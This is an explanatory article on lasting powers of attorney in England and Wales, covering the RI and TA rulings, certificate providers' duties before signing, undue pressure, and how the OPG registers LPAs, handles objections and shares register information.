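The ruling concerns EPAs and does not bind courts in England and Wales. 39 Essex Chambers say that Poole's judgment leaves open whether an LPA donor needs capacity to make every decision the LPA hands over, though it is consistent with the view that the donor does not. It would be surprising if the answer differed for LPAs, since the 2005 Act tests capacity one decision at a time.

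### The Public Guardian v RI

The donor in *RI*, whom the court called RD, had a learning disability and chronic schizophrenia. In 2009 he lived with his mother. He took buses on his own, did some of the shopping and cooking, and played the banjo.

That December his mother consulted a legal executive, JH, about her will and how to provide for RD after her death. Elliot, who acted for the Public Guardian, writes in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* that she was advised to leave RD's inheritance in trust and to have an LPA put in place for him. RD came to the office some days later at her request. On 17 December he signed an LPA for property and financial affairs that appointed his mother and his two brothers.

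JH was also the certificate provider. He saw RD alone, for about 30 minutes according to a relative. On the form he described his long experience with EPAs and LPAs and his ability to assess a donor's understanding. Schwehr's *When power of attorney is invalid* reports that he did not mention RD's learning disability. Afterwards, RD told his mother and sister-in-law that he had signed some very important papers so that his family could look after his money. The paperwork was in order, and the OPG registered the LPA.

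The mother died in 2015, and RD moved into a care home. In 2019 its manager raised concerns with the OPG. The attorneys had apparently refused to pay for a holiday in Blackpool, and the home wanted to know whether RD had received an inheritance. The OPG's investigation found no misconduct by the attorneys, but it raised doubts about whether RD had ever had capacity to appoint them.

A psychiatrist, Dr Ntanda, assessed RD that July. RD remembered signing something when his mother was there, which he connected with "this will thing". He didn't know who all his attorneys were or what authority they had, and he couldn't retain Ntanda's explanation. Ntanda concluded that RD lacked capacity to make or revoke an LPA. He thought RD had most likely lacked capacity in 2009 as well, because a learning disability is lifelong and he considered RD's to be static.

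The family answered that JH had assessed RD at the time, and that RD had gone downhill since losing his mother and his home. By then JH's firm had closed and nobody could trace him. Poole therefore had no evidence of what JH had asked, what RD had answered, or whether JH had any experience with learning disabilities. He said that in such a dispute a court should ideally have:

- evidence of the certificate provider's experience, and of either their usual practice or what they remember of the meeting;
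- evidence from carers and family about the donor's abilities at the time and any change since;
- medical, benefits or care records from around the date of signing;
- an expert assessment of the donor's present capacity, with a reasoned opinion about the past.

Poole accepted that he should not set the standard too high, but found that RD had not met it. RD may have understood that he was signing something important about money and that people he trusted would take care of it, but he had not been able to understand the scope of the powers, when the attorneys could use them, or what would happen if he didn't sign. The family's account of his decline did not persuade Poole that his ability had been materially different in 2009.

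Since RD had lacked capacity, the LPA had never been valid, so there was nothing to revoke. Poole directed the Public Guardian to cancel the registration, and an independent deputy was to take over RD's finances. The brothers had acted without authority, but section 14 of the Act protected them because they hadn't known that the LPA was invalid.

The evidence for this outcome was quite thin. Ntanda met RD nearly ten years after the signing, and his conclusion about 2009 depended on the disability having stayed the same. That kind of inference is much less reliable for dementia. In *Furley Page LLP v KFL*, a 2025 dispute over legal fees, the judge knew that a barrister with dementia had capacity in October 2019 and had lost it by June 2021. The decline in between was gradual, and the judge called fixing a date for the loss "a challenging process".

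### Who has to prove it?

Poole presumed that RD had capacity in 2009 and put the burden on the Public Guardian to prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Lush had taken the same approach in *Re Collis*, relying on *Re W*, a Court of Appeal case about an EPA in which two siblings objected to a power their mother had given to the eldest child. According to the legal database i-law, the court held that the burden stayed on the objectors throughout, even once there was some evidence that the mother had not understood.

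39 Essex Chambers doubt that this is right for LPAs. *Re W* turned on the wording of the 1985 Act, which put the burden on objectors. Section 22 of the 2005 Act simply allows the court to decide whether an LPA met the requirements. The presumption of capacity and the duty to help a person decide are also written in the present tense, and nobody can now help RD with a decision he made in 2009. The family had no lawyer and made no legal arguments, and RD was not a party, so Poole heard no challenge to the usual view.

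*Capacity in the rear view mirror*, published on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, proposes an approach that courts already use for wills. Once someone raises proper doubts about the person's past capacity, those who rely on the document must produce evidence that the person had it. Lush himself had seen the attraction of shifting the burden in 2003, when he told a parliamentary committee that an automatic presumption of capacity "potentially favours abusers" and gave the example of a woman of 85 with dementia who hands a door-to-door salesman a cheque for £5,000.

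Changing who bears the burden of proof would not have saved RD's LPA, since the Public Guardian bore it and still won. The change would matter most where the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In those cases it could be hard on honest attorneys, because the best evidence of what a donor understood often comes from a private meeting with the certificate provider that the attorneys did not attend.

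For now the courts are keeping to the older approach. The judge in *Furley Page* put the burden on the person alleging incapacity. The Court of Protection did the same in May 2025 in *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, which concerned a woman's past capacity to conduct court proceedings. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection case update* (2025) summarises that case. Neither case was about an LPA, so a court could still decide differently for LPAs.

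## What must the certificate provider do before signing?

In *RI*, nobody could tell the court what the certificate provider had asked the donor. In *TA v The Public Guardian*, which Mrs Justice Lieven decided on appeal in December 2023, the certificate provider described the conversation herself. The donor lost both her LPAs because the certificate provider had asked her too little.

### TA v The Public Guardian

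The donor, KA, was 92 by the time of the judgment and had a daughter, TA, and two sons. According to Dunkley's *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider*, KA made an LPA for property and financial affairs in June 2019 that appointed all three children, and revoked it in July 2020. In January 2021 she made another, with TA as the only attorney. That April she made one for health and welfare, again appointing only TA. The OPG had registered both 2021 LPAs by the end of June.

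The certificate provider for both, whom the court called X, was a close family friend and TA's former mother-in-law. The OPG's guide tells donors not to use in-laws but doesn't mention former ones.

In September 2021 one of the sons instructed a solicitor to help KA revoke the new LPAs and appoint all three children again. The solicitor saw KA and concluded that she lacked the capacity to make an LPA. The OPG then investigated. In December KA apparently wanted her three children to act together, according to the WTLR report. A Court of Protection visitor found that she had no idea why TA was the sole attorney. A judge suspended both LPAs in June 2022.

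The OPG also wrote to X, and Wyard (2024) quotes her reply in *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*. X said she "just asked [KA] if she was happy about it, and she was". They had spoken by phone, and X expected that KA's partner had been in the room. KA had sounded cheerful, so X didn't feel she was under pressure. KA had not said whom she wanted as her attorneys or how they should act.

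X seems to have been honest, and she was the kind of old friend the acquaintance route is meant for. But she couldn't have learned from her question why KA had replaced three attorneys with one.

The Public Guardian asked the court to find the LPAs invalid. Parklane Plowden's *TA v the Public Guardian and duties of a Certificate Provider* (2024), a note by the Public Guardian's barrister, explains that the application originally had two grounds. At the hearing the Public Guardian pursued only one, that X had not made the necessary checks of KA's understanding. The outcome therefore didn't depend on whether KA had capacity in early 2021.

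Her Honour Judge McCabe, who heard the case first, agreed with the Public Guardian. A certificate provider must give an opinion, not merely witness a signature, so they must take some steps to satisfy themselves of what they certify. She couldn't see how X had done so without asking KA the sort of questions that the OPG's investigator later asked X. She denied that this imposed any "supremely onerous duties" and called it basic common sense.

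### Is a signed certificate enough?

TA appealed, arguing that the Act requires an LPA to include a certificate and that her mother's LPAs included one. She said that neither the Act nor the Regulations set out any steps a certificate provider must take before signing, so X could satisfy herself however she chose. TA also relied on the presumption of capacity, arguing that under McCabe a donor with full capacity could lose her LPA because somebody else had not asked enough questions.

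TA's reading has some merit, because banks and hospitals can see a signature but not the conversation behind it, and a donor has little control over how carefully a friend acts as certificate provider. The Public Guardian's barrister replied that this reading led to an absurd result, since a certificate would be valid even if the person who signed it had never spoken to the donor.

Lieven dismissed the appeal. She began with the wording of the Act, which requires the provider to certify that they hold an opinion on particular matters. If the provider has not formed that opinion, the document isn't the certificate the Act requires. Section 22 lets the court decide whether an LPA met the requirements, so the court can check whether the opinion existed.

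She also considered the certificate's purpose, which is to protect the donor at the time of signing. In theory a court can deal with a bad LPA later, but only if someone brings the case, and in many cases nobody will. The presumption of capacity did not help TA either, because a donor may have capacity and still not have read the document. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* sums up the ruling as confirming that certificate providers must "actually engage their brain".

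The decision is less clear about how much thought is enough. McCabe said that the opinion must be reasonably held, and Lieven upheld her approach, but Lieven's stated reasons concern whether there was an opinion at all. Nobody argued on appeal that X had formed one. A harder case would be a friend who asked three poor questions and sincerely but wrongly concluded that the donor understood. Another would be a friend who had discussed the LPA with the donor for months but asked nothing on the day. That friend probably has a sound opinion, though it might be difficult to prove.

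Both of KA's LPAs were invalid. She had already revoked the 2019 one, so the ruling didn't bring back the three-attorney arrangement her son had wanted. If she still lacked capacity, she couldn't make a new LPA, and someone would have to apply to become her deputy for property and financial affairs. She might have nobody with formal authority to make decisions about her care, because the court usually declines to appoint health and welfare deputies. The Law Society explains that carers, doctors and relatives can make most of those decisions together.

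No later reported case seems to have departed from Lieven's reading. The 2026 Cornford ruling was about who may certify, not what they must do first.

### What can be repaired

*LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, the OPG's guide, allows a person who writes the wrong date or address to cross it out, correct it and initial the change. If the certificate page has to be redone, the same certificate provider must do it.

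Under paragraph 3 of Schedule 1 to the Act, if a document differs from the official form in an immaterial way, the Public Guardian must treat it as good enough. If the difference is more serious, the court may declare that the document is to be treated as if it were in the proper form, provided that the people who signed it intended to create an LPA. This could help, for example, a family whose donor used an out-of-date form and has since lost capacity. The court can also remove an instruction that the law doesn't allow and leave the rest of the LPA in place.

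None of this would have helped KA, because paragraph 3 is about the form of a document and the defect in her LPAs was X's lack of any opinion on the matters she certified. A declaration that the paperwork was in order couldn't supply that missing opinion. X couldn't fix the problem by asking KA better questions in 2022 either, because the certificate concerns what the donor understood when she signed.

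If the court decides under section 22 that an LPA did not meet one of the requirements for creating it, the court must direct the Public Guardian to cancel the registration, even if the attorney is doing a good job. If the court instead finds that someone used fraud or undue pressure to get the donor to sign, it may refuse to let the LPA be registered or, if the donor lacks capacity, revoke it, but it doesn't have to do either.

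So a court that finds a son bullied his mother into signing can choose whether to revoke the LPA, but it must treat the document as invalid if the friend who signed the certificate never formed an opinion on whether she was pressured. This is because a document signed under pressure can still be an LPA until the court revokes it, while one without a genuine certificate never was. The result still looks strange, and it can be harsh on a donor who understood everything and whose friend was merely lazy.

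Section 14 limits the effect of an invalid LPA on other people. For example, a bank that followed TA's instructions in 2021 would be protected unless it knew that the LPA was invalid.

### Steps before signing

The Act still doesn't list any steps, so certificate providers have to put them together from guidance. The OPG's guide is for the public and the Law Society's practice note is for solicitors. Several law firms have also published advice. Together they suggest roughly this procedure:

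1. Read the form. The OPG expects the provider to read at least the pages on legal rights and responsibilities and the certificate itself. They also need to know who the attorneys are and what instructions the donor has given, or they can't tell whether the donor's answers are right.
2. See the donor in private. The OPG's guide says that this should happen "if possible", without attorneys or anyone else in the room. The Law Society tells solicitors to insist on it where necessary, even if it takes longer and costs more. Solicitors Journal suggests giving relatives a written explanation of why they have to leave.
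3. Ask open questions. The law firm Stone King would start by having the donor explain what an LPA is. A donor can say yes to a closed question without having understood it.
4. Ask how the LPA came about. Burges Salmon's *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider* recommends asking whether the donor has concerns about the document or the way it was prepared, and whether there is anything else the provider should know.
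5. Have the conversation close to the time of signing. The provider signs after the donor, on the same day or as soon as possible afterwards.
6. Write down the questions, the answers and the conclusions.
7. Refuse to sign if in doubt.

The certificate is about the donor's understanding at the moment of signing, but the provider doesn't have to be there. The Ministry of Justice called this "an oddity of the system" and said in 2022 that it would investigate combining the provider's role with that of the donor's witness. A provider who talks to the donor on Monday may be certifying what she understood on Thursday. This makes no difference for most people, but it could make the certificate wrong for someone whose dementia is worse on some days than others.

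Notes are useful mainly if somebody later challenges the LPA. Wyard advises solicitors to record the donor's answers and why they found them persuasive. Elliot, drawing on *RI*, would add how the provider adapted the conversation to the donor's impairment, and how they allowed for well-meaning relatives who had prompted the donor to make the LPA. The Law Society says to keep the notes for as long as necessary and at least until registration. That minimum looks too short, because nobody questioned KA's LPAs until after the OPG had registered them, and in *RI* the questions began nearly ten years after the donor signed.

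A certificate provider doesn't need proof that something is wrong to refuse, though refusing can be awkward, particularly for a friend. The Ministry says that anyone who believes the donor doesn't understand the document should not sign. Solicitors Journal says that a solicitor who doubts the client's capacity shouldn't go ahead with the form just because a friend of the client is willing to certify it.

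A refusal does not necessarily stop the LPA. The form has no place to record that an earlier provider declined, so a determined relative can look for someone less careful. In 2022 the Ministry said it would give certificate providers a way to raise concerns directly with the OPG. A provider who suspects abuse can already contact the OPG, the police or social services, but a neighbour acting as provider who has declined to sign may not think to.

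### Looking for pressure

The Act doesn't define undue pressure. The word "undue" suggests that ordinary persuasion is allowed, and it would be odd if it weren't, since many people make an LPA only because their children keep reminding them. A daughter who tells her father every Sunday to get the forms done is probably helping him. It is different if he signs because he is afraid she will stop visiting, or because he no longer feels able to say no.

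Some circumstances should prompt more questions:

- The donor has recently changed attorneys and can't say why.
- The attorney arranged the meeting, brought the completed form or chose the certificate provider.
- The attorney answers for the donor or is reluctant to leave the room.
- The donor depends on the attorney for housing, meals or company.
- The donor's reasons sound like somebody else's words.

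None of these signs proves that anyone pressured the donor. In honest families too, the child who lives nearest usually does the paperwork and drives the parent to appointments. In KA's case, there had been a recent change of attorneys and another person was probably in the room during the conversation, but the court did not find that anyone had pressured her.

X relied on KA's cheerful voice, which was weak evidence because a donor is more likely to hide pressure if someone else can hear her. X also couldn't see who else was there or how KA reacted to them. A video call would have been a little better, but someone off camera can still listen.

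Meeting the donor in private is the main protection, but it has limits, because the donor may have rehearsed what to say and may be going home with the attorney afterwards. JH saw the donor in *RI* alone, but the donor was there because his mother had asked him to come. A certificate provider who is an old friend may still notice that a donor who always spoke warmly of her younger son has suddenly left him out.

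### An example interview

Suppose Maureen, aged 84, is making an LPA for property and financial affairs, with her son Mark as sole attorney. She also has a daughter, Helen. The form lets Mark act as soon as the OPG has registered it. Maureen has asked Ian, a former colleague she has known for 20 years, to be the certificate provider. Ian reads the form, asks Mark to go out for half an hour, and sits down with Maureen just after she has signed.

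| Ian's question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is this document for? | "So Mark can see to my money, even if my mind goes." | "It's for the bank. Mark knows about it." |
| What will Mark be able to do? | "Pay the bills and use my savings. He could even sell the flat, but it has to be for my good." | "Just fetch my pension." |
| When can he start? | "When that office has put it on their list. While I'm all right he has to ask me." | "When I'm dead. It's like a will." |
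| Why Mark, and not Helen as well? | "Helen's in Canada and she hates forms. I've told her." | "Mark said there could only be one." |
| What if you didn't have one? | "If I got muddled, a court might have to choose someone. That takes ages." | "I don't know. Mark says I need it." |
| Whose idea was it? | "Mine, after my sister had her stroke. Mark got the form." | "His. He gets cross if I ask about it." |
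| What if you changed your mind? | "I'd cancel it. I can do that as long as I still understand it." | "I couldn't. He'd stop coming to see me." |
| Does anything about it worry you? | "Only whether he'll keep the receipts." | She looks at the door and asks when Mark will be back. |

If Maureen gives the adequate answers, Ian can reasonably sign once he has checked that nothing else would prevent the LPA from being created. He might ask whether Mark is bankrupt and check whether he himself is in any of the disqualified groups. He then writes down the date, who was in the house, what he asked and what Maureen said. Her worry about the receipts isn't a reason to refuse, and it suggests she has thought about how Mark might behave.

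If Maureen gives the inadequate answers, Ian should refuse, but they are not all equally serious. She may think the document works like a will only because nobody has explained it. Ian or a solicitor can explain it in plain words and ask her again later, and if she then understands it, she can sign a new form. Explaining won't help with her fear that Mark will stop visiting. Even if that were her only inadequate answer, Ian should refuse, because he could not honestly say that nobody was putting undue pressure on her.

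Mixed answers are more likely in practice. Maureen might know exactly what Mark could do but be unable to say why she left Helen out. Ian can't decide on that alone, since people may have private reasons or just prefer one child. He could ask whether she would like Helen to know about the LPA, and see how she reacts. If he is still unsure, he can suggest that she talk to a solicitor on her own before anyone goes further.

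If Ian had asked only whether she was happy with the form, Maureen would probably have said yes in every version of this interview.

### Is it an assessment of capacity?

The Law Society and the government disagree about whether certificate providers are assessing the donor's mental capacity. The disagreement became public in the government's 2021 consultation on reform.

In the government's view, the certificate is about whether the donor understands the LPA. Because the donor is presumed to have capacity, the provider doesn't have to establish it, but does have to talk to the donor and decide whether they understand the document. If they don't, the provider should refuse to sign. A lack of understanding may be a sign that the donor lacks capacity, but it is enough to justify refusal without a capacity assessment.

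The Law Society told the Ministry that this position "is wrong and should be corrected". It wanted providers to assess capacity and to declare that they understood their role and knew they might have to appear before the Court of Protection. The Law Society's *Can I be my aunt's certificate provider*, an answer to a member of the public, describes professional providers as people who can show "relevant expertise in determining mental capacity". Regulation 8 requires only competence to make the judgments in the certificate.

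The Law Society argued that a provider cannot certify understanding just by relying on the presumption of capacity, and must take a positive step such as asking relevant questions. The government accepted this, and *TA* has since given it legal force. X's phone call would therefore have been inadequate on either side's view.

They would differ over the donor 39 Essex Chambers describe, who understands the LPA but can't weigh it up. Suppose Maureen could explain everything Mark would be able to do, but agreed with whatever Ian had last suggested, first that Mark was a good choice and then that he was a bad one. She understands the document but may well lack capacity to make it. If the certificate is only about understanding and pressure, Ian might still sign.

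The wording of the Act seems to give him a reason not to. The certificate also states that nothing else would prevent the document from creating an LPA, and a donor's lack of capacity would prevent it. If Ian has noticed that Maureen can't weigh the decision, he can't honestly certify that nothing prevents it. So the disagreement may be about whether he must look for incapacity or only respond to it if he notices it.

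An assessment of capacity wouldn't be enough either. A retired judge who has capacity might sign the form unread because her son is in a hurry. She wouldn't know what she had signed, so a certificate provider should refuse to sign until she has read it. Lieven used much the same example to explain why the certificate covers more than capacity. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy notes that Lieven also appeared to assume that the provider considers capacity, as Poole had in *RI*. Both sides can therefore find support in her judgment. During the passage of the Powers of Attorney Act 2023, proposals to amend the 2005 Act to settle the point failed.

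The choice of description also affects who will be willing to do the job. A neighbour may be happy to confirm that Maureen knows what she is doing, but not to carry out something called a mental capacity assessment. More donors would then have to pay a doctor or a solicitor, which the government wants to avoid. But a provider who believes that capacity is not their concern may ignore obvious signs of confusion. Their notes will also be less useful if a court later has to decide whether the donor had capacity.

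The Law Society is probably right about what a good conversation has to cover. But the government has the better case for not calling it an assessment, at least while friends and neighbours can certify. The form could avoid the word "capacity" and ask whether the provider saw any sign that the donor couldn't remember or weigh the information.

### What happens to a careless certificate provider

Very little usually happens to a friend who signs carelessly. The Act creates no offence of giving a certificate without proper enquiry and sets no penalty for it. In *TA* the Public Guardian applied to cancel the LPAs, not to punish X. But someone who signs a certificate knowing it is false might be committing fraud.

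A careless friend may still have to answer questions from the OPG, and the Law Society warns that the Court of Protection may call them to account for their opinion. That could happen years later and in front of the donor's quarrelling relatives. Most friends who agree to sign have probably never heard of this risk, so it is unlikely to make them more careful.

Professionals have more to lose, because a regulator can discipline them, as happened to Ugoh, and a client can sue them for negligence if careless work causes a loss. That loss might include the cost of a deputyship that a valid LPA would have avoided, or money taken by a dishonest attorney. Solicitors may still face these risks if they certify as a friend. According to the Law Society, the court may expect a higher standard of care and skill from a solicitor if the donor is a client or former client. It advises retired solicitors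 to consider whether the donor has really chosen them for their legal knowledge.

A donor probably could not recover damages from an unpaid friend. The donor would have to show that the friend had taken on a legal duty of care, and that the loss would not have happened if the friend had asked proper questions. There seems to be no reported case of a court ordering a lay certificate provider to pay damages. The donor may also have lost the capacity to bring a claim by the time the mistake comes to light, so a deputy or someone else would have to bring it for them. The attorney is unlikely to do so if their own authority depends on the careless certificate.

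## What does registration check, and what does the register show?

Once everyone has signed the LPA, it can go to the OPG for registration. Registration delays the attorney's authority so that some people can object, makes the LPA's existence public, and gives the attorney proof of authority to show a bank or a care home. The OPG doesn't test whether the donor understood the document as part of registration.

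### From application to entry

Either the donor or the attorneys can apply for registration. Attorneys appointed jointly, who must agree on every decision, have to apply together. If they are appointed jointly and severally, so that each can also act alone, any one of them can apply. The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* will change these rules, but the relevant provisions are not yet in force. There is no deadline for applying, so a donor can leave a signed form unregistered for years.

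Before applying, the applicant sends a notice (form LP3) to each of the people to notify. The applicant then signs the last part of the LPA form and posts the whole document to the OPG. According to the government's page *Register a lasting power of attorney*, the fee is £92, or £184 for a donor who makes both kinds. It rose from £82 in November 2025. Donors who earn less than £12,000 can apply for a reduction, and some who receive benefits pay nothing. Eligibility for the reduction depends on the donor's income, even when an attorney applies.

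The applicant also states, by signing, that they have told the people to notify, but the form doesn't require proof. Under Schedule 1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an applicant who knowingly makes a false statement on an important point commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years.

If the donor applied, the OPG then writes to tell the attorneys. If one or more attorneys applied, it writes to the donor and to any attorney who didn't apply. Where there seems to be good reason, the OPG must also arrange for someone to explain the notice to the donor in person, using simple language or pictures if necessary. The explanation is meant to make sure the donor knows about the application, not to check their understanding a second time.

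The Public Guardian must wait four weeks after the last of these letters before registering the LPA. In April 2013 the government cut the wait from six weeks to four, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian (Amendment)* (2013).

When the waiting period ends, the Public Guardian must register the LPA unless the document is badly made, it contains an instruction that the law doesn't allow, a deputy's powers would conflict with the attorney's, or someone has made an objection that meets the rules. The Act gives the Public Guardian no general discretion to refuse an LPA because something about the family seems odd.

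After registering an LPA, the OPG keeps a copy, tells the donor and the attorneys, and posts the original back. A registered paper LPA has a registration stamp on its front page, "VALIDATED-OPG" perforated along the bottom of every page, or both.

### What the OPG looks at

Staff mostly check what they can see on the form. All 20 pages must be there, including the blank ones. The signatures must be in the right order (donor, certificate provider, attorneys), and a form with correction fluid on it fails. Which?'s *Power of attorney fees rise this month* (2025) puts the number of rejected applications in the tens of thousands. For some mistakes, the OPG lets the applicant reapply within three months for £46.

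A strict check of the paperwork has some value, because the order of the signatures shows that the certificate provider at least had a completed form to read. But the certificate page contains only the provider's name and address, a signature and a date below the printed statement. Staff can't tell from it how long the provider talked to the donor, or whether they talked at all. In an ordinary case, staff don't meet the donor, the attorneys or the provider.

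The OPG registered the LPAs in both *RI* and *TA*. If X had written "I just asked her if she was happy" next to her signature, the OPG would have had good grounds to refuse registration, because the document didn't contain a genuine certificate. But the OPG had no reason to ask X about that conversation.

A ten-minute phone call to the certificate provider for each of the roughly 6,300 applications that arrive on an average working day would keep about 150 people busy full time. Calling only about a random sample, or only about donors who had named nobody to notify, would take far less staff time. Either approach would give certificate providers some reason to expect a question before the LPA takes effect.

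### How long it takes

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) had nearly 1.6 million applications to handle in 2025 to 2026. It took an average of 45 working days to register each power and send it out, against a target of 40. That was four days quicker than the year before and its fastest performance since 2019 to 2020. On the busiest day, 11,645 applications arrived. The OPG attributes part of the year's surges to people applying before the fee went up.

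The average is nine weeks, so the compulsory four-week wait for objections accounts for less than half of it. In *Powers of Attorney*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sackman (2025) gives the aim as eight weeks, including those four. She says the OPG had cleared its pandemic backlog by November 2024 but then fell slightly behind again because of rising demand and a power cut.

The delay makes little difference to a healthy donor who is planning ahead, but it is more of a problem if the donor has already lost capacity when the family sends off the form. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions* (2025), a guide for banks and utility companies written with their regulators, gives the example of Ethan, who has a head injury and is paying for a phone service he can't use. His brother Noah is named as attorney but can't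 yet close the account. The guide suggests that the company might accept a doctor's letter or suspend the account until the OPG registers the LPA, though a care home waiting for its fees may be less flexible.

### Objections

Who can object, and where they must do so, depends on the reason for the objection. The table is based on the Act, the 2007 Regulations and the government's page *Object to the registration of a power of attorney*.

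| Who objects | Grounds | Where | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor, when attorneys have applied | Any | OPG | Three weeks from the notice |
| An attorney or a person to notify | Factual: a death, a bankruptcy, a divorce between donor and attorney, an attorney who has lost capacity or stepped down | OPG | Three weeks from the notice |
| An attorney or a person to notify | Prescribed: the LPA doesn't meet the legal requirements, the donor has cancelled it, someone used fraud or undue pressure, or an attorney is acting against the donor's best interests | Court of Protection, with notice to the OPG | Three weeks from the notice |
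| Anyone else | Prescribed grounds | Court of Protection | No three-week limit, but the OPG may register the LPA first |

The division between the OPG and the court is sensible because an official can confirm a death or a bankruptcy from a document, while a judge has to weigh evidence to decide whether a donor had capacity or whether her son bullied her. Thinking that the donor has chosen badly is not a ground for objection.

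A factual objection doesn't always prevent registration. If a donor appointed two attorneys jointly and severally and one has died, the other can usually still act, and the OPG can register the LPA for the survivor.

The donor's objection is the most powerful. If the donor objects, the OPG can't register the LPA unless an attorney satisfies a court that the donor lacks the capacity to object. A woman who signed because she was afraid of her son could therefore stop the LPA without proving that he had pressured her. But she has to read the letter and reply, and if her son lives with her, he may be the one who opens it. If he persuaded her to make the application herself, the OPG's letter before registration goes to him.

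An attorney or a "person to notify" can object to registration on prescribed grounds without paying a court fee. They need to tell the OPG as well as the court, so that the OPG holds off registration until the court decides. Otherwise, the OPG may go ahead.

Anyone else pays £421, and their application doesn't automatically stop registration. They also have to find out about the LPA in time, and searching the register won't help because it doesn't show pending applications. Suppose Maureen, the donor in the earlier example, didn't name her daughter Helen as a person to notify. Helen could search the register every week and find nothing until her brother Mark already had authority over their mother's money.

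The timing can also work against the people to notify. Their three weeks to object run from the applicant's notice, not from the date the OPG receives the application. If an attorney sends the notices and then waits a month to apply, the period could expire before the OPG has opened a file. Someone who misses the deadline can still ask the court to cancel the LPA after registration, or report a concern for the OPG to investigate, but by then the attorney may be using the LPA.

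So the waiting period protects donors who thought to name someone alert and willing to go to court. If a donor named nobody and appointed only one attorney, the four weeks may pass without any independent person knowing there is anything to object to.

### Removing unlawful instructions

The LPA form has a space for instructions, which attorneys must follow, and another for preferences, which they need only consider. Donors sometimes write instructions that the law doesn't allow. *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* gives several examples. A donor can't tell attorneys to help her die, to act in her husband's best interests instead of hers, or to choose their own replacements. Nor can she say that a replacement attorney should step in while the original one is on holiday.

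Whether a provision is valid can depend on its wording. An instruction that the attorneys must pay a grandchild's school fees is invalid, but a preference that they might do so is allowed. They may still need the court's permission if the gift is large.

If the OPG finds an instruction that would be ineffective or would stop the LPA from working, it can't delete the words. It must apply to the Court of Protection, which decides under section 23 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* what the instruction means and whether it can stay in the LPA. The OPG can't register the LPA until the court decides. The court can remove the instruction (lawyers call this severance), and the OPG then registers the rest with a note attached. If the LPA can't work without the instruction, the court can direct the OPG not to register it.

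The OPG made 965 of these applications in 2025 to 2026, about one for every 1,650 LPAs and EPAs it received. It made 1,220 the year before.

Severance usually saves an LPA that would otherwise be useless, but it can leave the donor with a different arrangement from the one they agreed to. The OPG's guide for companies gives the example of a fictional donor, Frank Dobbs, who appoints his two oldest children, Martha and John, as attorneys and adds that his youngest son, Frank Jr, should decide about selling the house. Frank Jr isn't an attorney, so the instruction is invalid. Once the court removes it, Martha and John can sell the house themselves.

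Frank may have trusted them with his savings only because someone else would decide about his home. The certificate provider certified that Frank understood the scope of the authority when he signed, but Frank was wrong about who would control his largest asset. If he still has capacity, he can cancel the LPA and make Frank Jr an attorney in a new one. If he has lost capacity, the options are the altered LPA or a deputy. The certificate provider could have prevented this by noticing the problem during the conversation.

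### Who can search the register

Anyone can ask the OPG to search the public register, free of charge and without giving a reason, but people can't browse it themselves. The searcher fills in the OPG's *Find out if someone has a registered attorney or deputy*, a short form that asks for the donor's full name, date of birth and address. The name and date of birth must match the register before the OPG will disclose anything. The OPG promises an answer within five working days in its guide for companies, but its *Your questions answered* (2025) says a search can take up to ten.

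The Office of the Public Guardian's *Public Guardian practice note (PN11)* sets out what the register contains:

- the donor's name and date of birth;
- the kind of power and the date of registration;
- whether it is still registered, or somebody has cancelled or revoked it;
- the attorneys' names and how they must make decisions;
- whether the donor included any restrictions, but not what they are.

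From this information, a hospital can find out whom to call, and Helen can learn that Mark is now their mother's attorney. But a bank can't tell whether Mark may sell investments, because it can't see the restriction that might forbid the sale.

The certificate provider's name isn't on the list either, and people can search only for a donor. Someone who discovered Cornford's fraud conviction couldn't have used a search to find the other donors whose LPAs he had certified. The OPG keeps a copy of every LPA it registers, so it could much more easily spot a certificate provider or an attorney who appears too often.

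Limiting searches makes sense because a register that anyone could browse would be very useful to fraudsters. It would list people who may be losing mental capacity and name those who control their money. The limit also means that the public can check on one donor they already know about but can't look for patterns across donors.

The OPG also holds information that isn't on the register, such as the contents of the LPA. Under regulation 32 it can release this information if there is good reason, but it must consider the applicant's connection with the donor and any harm disclosure might do. It shares such information with, for example, police forces investigating crime, public authorities with safeguarding concerns, and hospitals that can't find a patient's next of kin. Police, social services and the NHS have a separate route for urgent enquiries.

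### What an access code lets a bank see

Attorneys need to prove their authority far more often than strangers need to search the register. Since paper is slow to post and easy to lose, the OPG runs an online service called "Use an LPA". It works as follows:

1. After registration, the OPG sends the donor and each attorney an activation key. The key is valid for 12 months, but they can ask for another later.
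2. The donor or attorney opens an online account and uses the key to add the LPA to it.
3. They create an access code of 13 characters and give it to the bank. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, the code is valid for 30 days.
4. The bank enters the code, the donor's surname and its own name in a companion service, "View an LPA".

The bank then sees a one-page summary. It gives the names, addresses and dates of birth of the donor and attorneys, how the attorneys must make decisions, and the full text of any instructions and preferences. It also shows whether the LPA is still registered. The service records the bank's name and the date, so the donor and the other attorneys can see who has viewed the summary.

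The code therefore reveals much more than a public search, but only to someone the donor or an attorney has chosen. It is also more reliable than paper, because an attorney whom the donor dismissed last month may still have a stamped original that names him. When the OPG cancels a registration, the holder must hand in the document, but a dishonest attorney may keep it. For the same reason, the OPG tells companies not to accept a screenshot or printout of the summary.

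Proof of authority doesn't show that a transaction is a good idea. In another of the guide's examples, Gary wants to remortgage his cousin Stephen's house. The bank's employee checks the summary and finds that Stephen appointed Gary jointly with another relative, who must also agree. She contacts that relative and then Stephen, who may still have capacity.

### The 1.4 million older LPAs

The online service covers only LPAs registered since 1 January 2016. *Government has ‘no plans’ to update online service to incorporate 1.4m ineligible*, in Today's Wills and Probate, reports a written answer in which justice minister Catherine Atkinson put the number of older LPAs still on the register at 1,393,114. The service also excludes 337,081 registered EPAs, and together the two groups make up roughly a sixth of the register.

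Atkinson said the OPG had handled the older LPAs on a previous computer system, which doesn't work with the online service "without significant manual intervention". The government has no plans to add these older LPAs to the service.

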